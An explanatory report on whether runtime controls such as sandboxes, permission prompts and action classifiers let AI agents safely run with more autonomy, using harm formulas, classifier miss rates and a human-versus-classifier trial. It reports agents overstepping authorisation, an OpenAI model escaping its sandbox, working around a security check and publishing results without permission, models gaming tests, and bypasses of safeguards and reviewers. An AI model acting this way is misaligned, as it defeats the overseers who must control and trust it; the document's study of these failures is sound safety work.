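# Does runtime control let AI agents safely have more autonomy, or does it only defer the risk?

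## What runtime control is and what more autonomy means

Runtime control is any measure that checks, limits, stops or reverses the actions of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent while the agent is in use. Common forms are prompts that ask a person to approve a command, sandboxes that restrict access to parts of a computer, and automated reviewers that block risky actions. The subject became practical when companies began to offer such measures to replace step-by-step human approval. Supporters say good runtime control lets people safely give agents more autonomy, while sceptics say it makes people careless or overconfident, or delays the harm.

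Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or messaging other agents. Each action taken through a tool, such as reading or deleting a file, is a tool call. Most runtime controls check tool calls one at a time.

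Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weaker one can run unattended on a simple task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the European Union AI Act's definition of an AI system, which includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" but does not distinguish between the levels.

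### Four ways for autonomy to grow

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, which can be stored on the programmer's machine, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

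An agent can have more or less autonomy in handling the same request, depending partly on how many actions it can take between approvals. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In a looser mode, it can create, edit and delete most files inside the project folder without asking. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place.

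Runs can also get longer. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The user can watch a 45-second clean-up but may be away when a 45-minute one finishes.

Permissions widen when the agent can reach more. An agent limited to the local copy of the repository can ruin only that copy, but with credentials for the shared server it can also delete colleagues' branches or "force-push", which overwrites the shared history. The stakes can rise even when everything else stays the same. The same delete command might take an afternoon to repair in a hobby project but do far more harm in the repository from which a company runs its payment system.

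Feng and colleagues define autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent operates without the user's involvement. They call the range of tools it can use its "agency". An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background therefore has high autonomy and low agency. This distinction helps designers, but estimating harm requires both quantities. The broader definition, which counts actions, time, permissions and stakes, includes both.

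### Published scales

The scale that Feng and colleagues propose has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Their own illustration is an agent that researches an economic question. Applied to the repository, the levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | Cleaning up the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the clean-up and decides each step; the agent helps on request |
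| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which branches still matter |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step, such as deleting a shared branch |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes alone; the user can read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

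Other scales measure different things. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, ranks coding set-ups partly by how many agents work at once. His scale runs from one agent in one thread to an orchestrating program that works through a backlog while a person steps in only when something fails, which he calls "management by exception". Anthropic had Claude score individual tool calls from 1 to 10, separately for autonomy and risk. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, whereas deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 and 3.6. Plenty of highly autonomous work therefore carries little risk, and some of the riskier work happens under fairly close direction.

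In the same study, Claude classed only 0.8% of actions as apparently irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls sampled. Claude also had little information about the systems around each call.

### Training, testing and runtime control

Developers can also make agents safer through training and testing before release. Training changes the model so that it proposes fewer harmful actions, while testing measures what the model does under trial conditions. Runtime control deals with the actions a model proposes or takes in real use, without changing the model. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates techniques for developing safer models from monitoring and control during deployment.

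The three can partly substitute for one another. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous tendency can then reach users unnoticed, which leaves more for runtime controls to catch.

### How the main controls work

A permission prompt shows a person the proposed action and waits for an answer. This happens before the action can do any harm, and the person may know things that no software does, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch. But the prompt depends on the person reading and understanding the command. Bengio and colleagues add that some decisions come too fast for human review.

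A sandbox restricts an agent without relying on anyone's judgement. OpenAI describes two layers of control for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for permission. A sandbox blocks actions before they cause harm, although the agent can still damage anything inside the boundary. The restrictions also make the agent less useful. For example, blocking access to a shared server prevents the agent from deleting the wrong branches there, but also from deleting branches that should be removed.

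An action classifier is a model that judges each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page. Codex has a similar reviewer for actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

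Checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up across many of them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the shop lost money. Each sale could have looked normal on its own. Monitoring of whole runs covers the sequence of actions, either while the agent works or afterwards. When the review happens afterwards, the action has usually already taken effect. OpenAI (2026) reports that when security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI system reviews the logs of the original request, the tool calls and the approvals, and gives its analysis to the security team.

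Interruption stops a run partway, and either a user or a rule can trigger it. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user once its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Interruption prevents the remaining steps but doesn't undo the completed ones. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions by users, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

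Rollback acts after the harm by restoring an earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone saved the earlier state in full, before the action or in a version history.
- Whoever undoes the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

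The last condition rules out every disclosure, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. Even local recovery can go wrong. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they got the original text back but lost the edits another writer had made in the meantime. In Git, the standard tool for code history, the documented way to undo a commit failed to restore a merge that was still in progress. Claude Code's rewind function has a gap that matters for the clean-up example. According to Anthropic, it reverses the agent's direct file edits but does not track changes that shell commands make.

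There are fewer ways to undo an agent's actions outside the local machine. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and says it is even rarer for external effects such as payments. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent security, relies on rollback within the agent's own environment and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside it.

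### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a control separates harmful actions from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one tends to raise the other because harmful and harmless actions can look alike. For example, deleting an old branch looks the same whether or not a colleague needs it. A control that blocks every deletion lets no harmful deletions through, but it also blocks all the harmless ones.

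Waghmare and Sufi measured this trade-off by replaying recorded runs under different approval rules. They had 29 runs in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, and 1,209 harmless runs. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have caught 9 of the 29 attacks and produced 1,087 prompts in the harmless runs. A stricter rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have caught 18 attacks and produced 1,895 prompts.

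A control with more information can catch more without prompting the user much more often. A rule that also checked whether the agent had already read data in the same session would have caught all 29, with only nine more prompts than the read/write rule. The sample is small, and all eleven extra catches depend on treating web requests as a possible leak. Claude Code's classifier gets a similar benefit from extra reasoning. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check re-examines only what the filter flagged. Anthropic acknowledges that the slower check removes false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

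### Expected harm

A simple formula connects these quantities to the question of autonomy:

**H = N × p × m × L**

The expected harm is H = N × p × m × L, where N is the number of actions the agent takes without a person's approval, p is the share of those actions that would do harm if nothing stopped them, m is the miss rate (the share of harmful actions that the control fails to stop), and L is the average loss per harmful action. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 such actions, 1 in 1,000 would do harm, the control misses 10% of the harmful ones, and each harm costs $2,000. Then H = 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × $2,000 = $20,000. Without any control, m is 1 and the expected harm is $200,000.

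The safeguards work on different factors. Training lowers p, and a classifier lowers m. A sandbox can lower p by making some harmful actions impossible, and can lower L by confining the damage. Rollback and interruption mainly lower L. Permission prompts remove actions from N, but a person can approve a harmful action by mistake, so a fair comparison with a classifier must include the person's miss rate.

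H does not include false alarms, but whether people will tolerate the control depends on them. The example has 100 harmful actions and 99,900 harmless ones. A 1% false-alarm rate would block 999 harmless actions along with the 90 harmful ones the control catches, or about 11 harmless actions for every harmful one.

A miss rate measured on typical dangers is also a poor guide to expected harm if the control fails on the expensive ones. Suppose the 90 harmful actions that the control catches would have cost 1,000 dollars each, and the 10 that it misses cost 11,000 dollars each. The average loss is still 2,000 dollars and the miss rate is still 10%, but the remaining harm is 110,000 dollars instead of 20,000.

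The factors also change with autonomy. In OpenAI's illustration, replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer raises the number of actions that run without human approval from 9,280 to 9,993. N rises by less than 8%, but the 713 additional actions all run outside the sandbox, where p and L are probably higher.

### The two views

On one view, runtime control justifies more autonomy. If a control has a low and well-measured miss rate, N can grow a lot before H returns to its old level, and people get more work done with fewer interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues similarly that an automated check enables longer autonomous work.

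On the other view, the calculation wrongly holds some factors constant. Users who feel protected may hand over more work and riskier work, which is known as risk compensation, and they may stop checking what the agent does. The true miss rate may be higher than the rate measured in testing, or the control may only postpone a loss that is larger when it comes. In each case, H falls by less than the formula predicts and may even rise.

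The companies' own cautions partly support the sceptics. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped, and do not present the reviewer as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Either view can be true, depending on the deployment. If an agent tidies a local copy of a repository in a sandbox, with a complete backup, L is small and its user can reverse its mistakes, so its owner may have good reason to let it run for hours. If the same agent, with the same classifier, can delete branches on the shared server or write to customers, it can cause losses that no backup covers, and a miss rate that was acceptable in the sandbox may be far too high.

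## The argument that runtime control permits more autonomy

Supporters of runtime control argue that a good enough control justifies more autonomy even where an agent's mistakes are expensive. Their argument has five premises:

1. Fear of harm that nobody corrects in time is what holds autonomy back.
2. Runtime control lowers the miss rate.
3. People know the size of that improvement well enough to act on it.
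4. The extra work that people then delegate does not cancel the improvement.
5. People can take the autonomy back if the control proves weak.

The conclusion is that people can safely give agents more autonomy with the control than without it. This combines a claim about safety with a claim about behaviour. The safety claim is that more autonomy under the control would do no more harm than less autonomy did before, and it needs only premises 2 to 5. The behavioural claim is that better controls lead people to grant more autonomy. It also needs the premise about fear, because better controls have this effect only if fear of harm was what held people back.

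### What the conclusion loses if a premise fails

Suppose the agent in the earlier example takes 100,000 unapproved actions a month, with $20,000 of expected harm. The company running it then replaces the control, which misses 10% of harmful actions, with one that misses 2%. It can let the agent take 500,000 unapproved actions a month for the same expected harm, because 500,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $2,000 is also $20,000. In general, if the miss rate falls from m₀ to m₁ and nothing else changes, the number of actions can grow by a factor of m₀/m₁ before expected harm returns to its old level.

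| If this premise fails | What happens to the company | What remains of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of uncorrected harm holds autonomy back | It has other reasons for caution and stays at 100,000 actions; expected harm falls to $4,000 a month | More autonomy would be safe, but the control does not bring it about |
| The control lowers the miss rate | The rate stays at 10%, and 500,000 actions cost $100,000 a month | Nothing: harm grows in step with autonomy |
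| The improvement is well known | It believes the miss rate is 2% when it is really 8%, and 500,000 actions cost $80,000 a month | An increase to 125,000 actions would be justified, but the company cannot know that |
| Added exposure does not cancel the gain | It delegates 600,000 actions and riskier work, with an average loss of $5,000; harm is $60,000 a month | Each action is less likely to do harm, but total harm is higher |
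| Autonomy can be withdrawn | A mistake about the miss rate goes on costing money every month | The company has to be sure of the control before it starts |

In this example, the premise about exposure holds even if people delegate more, as long as exposure grows less than fivefold. If the company tripled the number of actions and kept the same kind of work, expected harm would still fall from $20,000 to $12,000.

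If a company can quickly spot a weak control and withdraw the agent's autonomy, it can also start with only a rough estimate of the control's miss rate. But for losses that happen all at once and cannot be repaired, such as the publication of customer records, the company needs good evidence about the control in advance.

Experiments can measure the miss rate, as a Claude Code trial with 1,053 testers did. The premises about fear and withdrawal depend on how organisations behave, and several surveys and incidents from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to them.

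### Who makes the argument

A cautious version of this argument appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents says that operators can relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, an approach it calls graduated autonomy. Under this approach, developers should base an agent's autonomy on performance data instead of fixing it in advance. The report also advises organisations that deploy agents to match oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. For example, a reliable agent might no longer need approval to edit a file but still need it to send a payment.

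However, a good record is mainly evidence about the agent, and the argument for runtime control also depends on evidence about the control. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 similar, independent actions without doing harm. By a standard statistical rule, its owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such actions do harm while the control is running. But the owner can't tell from the absence of harm whether the control stopped dangerous actions or the agent never proposed any. If it never proposed any, the record doesn't show what the control will do when the agent proposes one during a harder task.

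The Singapore paper also limits its recommended controls to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It excludes agents that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as engineered, which it describes as a broader risk.

Companies that sell agents give similar advice to their customers. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, recommends that users start with work they know how to verify and delegate bigger jobs as the results prove reliable. It also encourages them to give the model harder work than they usually give AI, including messy or unclear jobs that take days. These recommendations conflict, since the results of long and unclear jobs are the hardest to verify.

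Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software to businesses, makes a stronger claim than the Singapore authors, who say that a good record may justify more autonomy. Its *State of AI Agents* (2026) calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agentic systems at scale. Databricks uses "governance" to mean a layer that defines how AI systems use data and sets guardrails and usage limits, which overlaps with runtime control but is broader.

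### The release of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a runtime control helped Anthropic release a very capable "Mythos"-level model for general use. Two months earlier, the company had released the first model of this class only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release.

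Anthropic launched that version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June with misuse classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to extract the model's abilities in order to train a competitor. When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the harmful ones. A wider margin lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate, and Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier launch. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes each false alarm less disruptive, because the user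 still gets an answer.

The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts whole sessions and includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Outside testers in a paid programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

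All this concerned who could use the model and for what, which is a separate decision from how much autonomy to give it. A customer can run Fable 5 and approve every command, or run a weaker model for hours without approving any. The misuse classifiers work the same way in both cases, because they check for dangerous requests and outputs.

The two kinds of control also guard against different risks. When a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, neither the user nor the request is malicious, so a misuse classifier should let the request through. But the agent can still delete a colleague's work. Preventing that takes an action classifier, a sandbox or a person who checks the command.

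The release made more autonomy possible. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 can work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model except Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The classifiers therefore made a model suited to long unattended work available to many more people. But customers still had to decide how long to let it run and what it could access, and they can learn little from a low rate of misuse about how often the agent makes mistakes with their files.

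Access proved reversible, but with drawbacks for users. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals at once and could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. Its tests then showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that, according to the researchers' report, Fable 5 had found. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with more false alarms during ordinary coding.

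The 99% figure applies to a single known technique, so nobody could calculate from it what share of actual misuse the classifiers miss.

### What holds autonomy back?

Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class model from the public because it feared misuse. Companies have more mixed reasons for limiting what their own agents may do.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in full or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%.

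The interviews support the same conclusion. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a structure fixed in advance. For example, one team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and can make its own choices only within each step. Teams said they set step limits because the problems are complex, the agent's plans are unpredictable and long runs take time. They also said they currently prioritize quality and correctness over security.

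A runtime control does little about such concerns. If the insurance agent misreads a medical record and drafts a weak request, an action classifier would correctly allow both steps, because the agent has permission to read the record and write the draft. The mistake appears only later, when the insurer refuses to pay or the patient waits longer for treatment. Even a classifier that caught every dangerous command would not improve the drafts, and the clinic would still want a person to read them.

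Reliability and harm overlap, though. A wrong answer takes an expert a few minutes to correct, but it can do damage if nobody looks at it. Fear of uncorrected harm is a good description of two cases in *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. One developer set a minimum performance level of 80% for an agent that maintains computer systems, and said that below that level the agent would be actively harming the system. Another developer's agent caught the attention of the company's security team because it was trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level directory that contains all the others.

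The IBM developers had other reasons for caution. Their most common worry about the agents themselves was inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 raised. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and eight mentioned unclear responsibility when an agent does something wrong. Eleven ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking rules. A lower miss rate makes lawsuits rarer, but it doesn't determine whether the user, the employer or the software company has to pay.

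Developers also reported drawbacks to the controls themselves. Twenty-two said that reducing risk added engineering work, such as maintaining the guardrails as new attacks appear. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One said that the more an agent's makers limit its tools, the less valuable it becomes.

Lee and colleagues found that many controls worked by reducing the agent's autonomy. Seven developers made the agent ask a person to confirm or revise its actions, and 15 restricted it to predetermined actions, responses or formats. One team replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow. The argument that control permits autonomy therefore applies mainly to controls that take over work from a person, such as an action classifier that answers permission prompts. It also applies to a sandbox that still lets the agent do its job.

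The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their controls worked. This is a problem for the premise that people know the improvement well enough, because a company can't act on a change in the miss rate that it can't measure.

Both studies used limited samples. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Lee and colleagues interviewed one company's staff for an hour each and counted how many brought up a subject, which only roughly indicates what determined the product's design. Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025. Models released since then can do much longer tasks, and as agents become more reliable, fear of rare but serious harm may explain more of the caution that remains.

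The premise about fear looks strongest in coding. Software teams can check much of an agent's work automatically by compiling the code and running tests, whereas most of the other agents in the interviews had no fast signal of whether they were right. Because reliability is easier to check, the danger of a destructive command becomes a larger share of the remaining worry. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and that team kept the agent in a sandbox and tested its output rigorously before using it. This arrangement fits the argument well, though a single team cannot show how common it is.

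### Do governance tools make companies deploy more?

If fear of harm holds companies back, those with better controls should deploy more AI. Databricks reports this pattern among its customers. Companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production, and those using evaluation tools put nearly six times more. The data come from more than 20,000 organisations and mostly cover the year to October 2025.

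The correlation in these figures has at least three other possible explanations. Large companies have more AI projects and also more money for governance software. Companies that already run many projects may buy the tools to keep track of them. And a customer that does most of its work on Databricks will probably use more Databricks products of every kind, including governance tools, while a customer that builds its agents elsewhere appears in the data to have few projects.

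Company size alone could account for the whole difference. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 are large and run 60 AI projects each, while 900 are small and run two each. If 80 of the large companies and 45 of the small ones buy a governance tool that has no effect, the 125 buyers average about 39 projects and the other 875 companies average about 3.3, a nearly 12-fold difference.

Comparing similar companies, or the same companies before and after they adopted the tools, would rule out part of this. The best evidence would come from randomly choosing which companies get the tools first. Databricks describes no such comparison. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, calls the relationship a strong correlation and says the results cannot be statistically generalized to all companies, although a Databricks director told the site that the large customer base should make them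 broadly meaningful.

The figures also count projects in production, not how much autonomy each agent has. A project counts the same whether its agent acts alone for a day or asks a person to approve each step, so a company could put 12 times as many projects into production while giving every agent less autonomy than before.

Databricks benefits if customers believe the claim. It sells a governance product called AI Gateway, whose use grew sevenfold in nine months, and it earns more when customers run more AI projects on its platform. Companies that sell models have a similar interest. Anthropic charges developers for Fable 5 by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so longer runs generally bring in more revenue. These interests are a reason to want evidence from people who do not sell the tools, though they do not make the claims false.

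### Withdrawing autonomy at OpenAI

A company needs to be able to change its mind when it has trusted a control too much. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company did so that year with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. It acted outside the limits of its sandbox and worked around a security check that blocked its goal. Earlier models usually stopped at such obstacles, but this one kept trying. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable, and the problem became clear only from the whole sequence.

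OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring limited internal use. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows an entire run and can pause it. When it does, the user examines what happened and decides whether the model may continue.

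OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It doesn't give the catch rate, the number of situations replayed or the false-alarm rate. The share of misses could have fallen from, say, 80% to 40% or from 20% to 1%, and these would justify very different amounts of autonomy.

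The replay has other limits. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action each time, because its behaviour varies and the company could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. A replay with no incident may mean only that the model behaved well that time. And since OpenAI designed its improvements in response to known failures, their success on those failures is weak evidence that they would work on new ones. More encouragingly, the company's monitoring had detected no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, though it could have missed some.

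The episode supports the premise that autonomy can be withdrawn. OpenAI noticed a problem, stopped using a valuable model and restored access only under closer supervision. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the users were a limited number of OpenAI's own staff and the company controlled the model, the monitoring and the access. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, by contrast, customers around the world lost the model for almost three weeks. A business that has reorganised its work around an agent may hesitate longer before switching it off, particularly if the people who used to do the work have moved on.

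Withdrawal also came too late to undo one of the failures. The model had published some results on a public site, although it had permission to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and several later entries in a public competition built on the idea. The disclosure did little damage, but OpenAI could not have taken back confidential data either.

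In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objects that it restored access without solving the underlying problem. The blogger thinks the model still puts its task above its instructions, and that OpenAI mostly got better at catching it. Fixing each failure as it appears might work for a while, but the blogger expects a more capable model to find ways around the safeguards that nobody anticipated. The blogger also complains that OpenAI does not explain why its earlier system caught the incident only after it happened.

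The criticism is too strong if it means that OpenAI only added guards, because the company also changed the model's training. The criticism is harder to rebut on the remaining risk. OpenAI's own examples of low-severity misses include actions that went beyond what the task needed, so the model still sometimes overstepped. When OpenAI restored access, it relied on the monitor to catch the serious cases, but the published results give no miss rate by which an outsider could judge that decision.

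Operators can withdraw autonomy only after they notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how staff responding to earlier trouble failed to grasp the importance of warning signs that a different team saw in late May. In July, another internal model, which OpenAI was evaluating with fewer safeguards than its deployed systems have, caused a security incident, and OpenAI then delayed some of its training runs. Discovering a problem late can be expensive. In the earlier example, a company that believes its control misses 2% of harmful actions when it really misses 8% loses an extra $60,000 a month. The error costs about $14,000 if the company discovers it after a week and about $83,000 if that takes six weeks.

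## Does an automated check catch more than a person does? The Claude Code trial

The 2% and 8% in that example are hypothetical. Several groups have measured miss rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, and one trial compared it with people. These measurements test the premise that runtime control lowers the miss rate. The measured rates range from about 6% to 81%, largely because some tests used obvious dangers and others used requests with unclear limits.

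### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, an action normally goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code looks for a rule that the user or the user's organisation has set. A rule can allow a type of action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit most files inside the project folder without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.
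4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves an action.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from the classifier because users can review them later through version control. Auto mode also keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. But it sets aside rules broad enough to allow any Python script, because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the classifier.

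Most actions pass the classifier's quick filter, and the rest go to its slower second stage. At both stages, the classifier is instructed to check the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then the user's request. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" should not permit a mass deletion.

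Returning to manual approval works only if someone is there to answer. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the number of blocked actions reached either limit. Under the current rules, it refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

### The March 2026 error rates

When Anthropic described auto mode on 25 March 2026, it published error rates for three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, real cases in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised, and artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

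| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 tool calls, but it also more than doubled the number of overreaching actions the classifier missed.

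The 17% is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to only nine misses out of 52. A standard 95% range contains every true miss rate p that satisfies this condition:

**|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)**

The solution ranges from about 9% to 30%. In the earlier example, where an agent proposes 100 harmful actions a month and each costs $2,000, expected monthly harm could therefore range from about $19,000 to $59,000.

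This range accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that went unnoticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people, its true miss rate on overreaching actions is higher than the rate in the sample.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user may ask an agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes. That request doesn't mention overwriting the project's shared history, but the classifier may treat the request as consent to do so. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

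Anthropic still put the catch rate at roughly 83% in May. It also noted that classifiers affect what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. A tight boundary, such as a sandbox, is a better reason to relax oversight.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

The March figures did not show whether the classifier was better than a person, because Anthropic had not measured how many dangerous actions people miss. Anthropic published a comparison of the two in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

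Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. This was a planted test, a harmless imitation of a dangerous action that measures whether a person or control catches it. Approving the prompt never ran the command.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

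| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers were even less help with the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This overlap in what they missed also supports the suspicion that the March sample made the classifier look better than it was, because the sample relied on cases that somebody had noticed.

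The testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and auto mode, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

The human result comes from 1,053 sessions, so chance affects it only slightly, and its 95% range is about 12% to 16%. The classifier's result is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier was tested on the same commands repeatedly, and its catch rate on other commands could be quite different.

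### Was it a fair comparison?

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. A programmer whose own work is at risk may read prompts more carefully, and may also know that a colleague still needs a particular branch. But people often take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them, so it is unclear whether the trial underestimates or overestimates how much a person catches.

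The test commands also favoured the classifier because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones. In March, the classifier had mostly recognised danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the command. A fairer test of everyday risk would include more commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't mean to authorise them.

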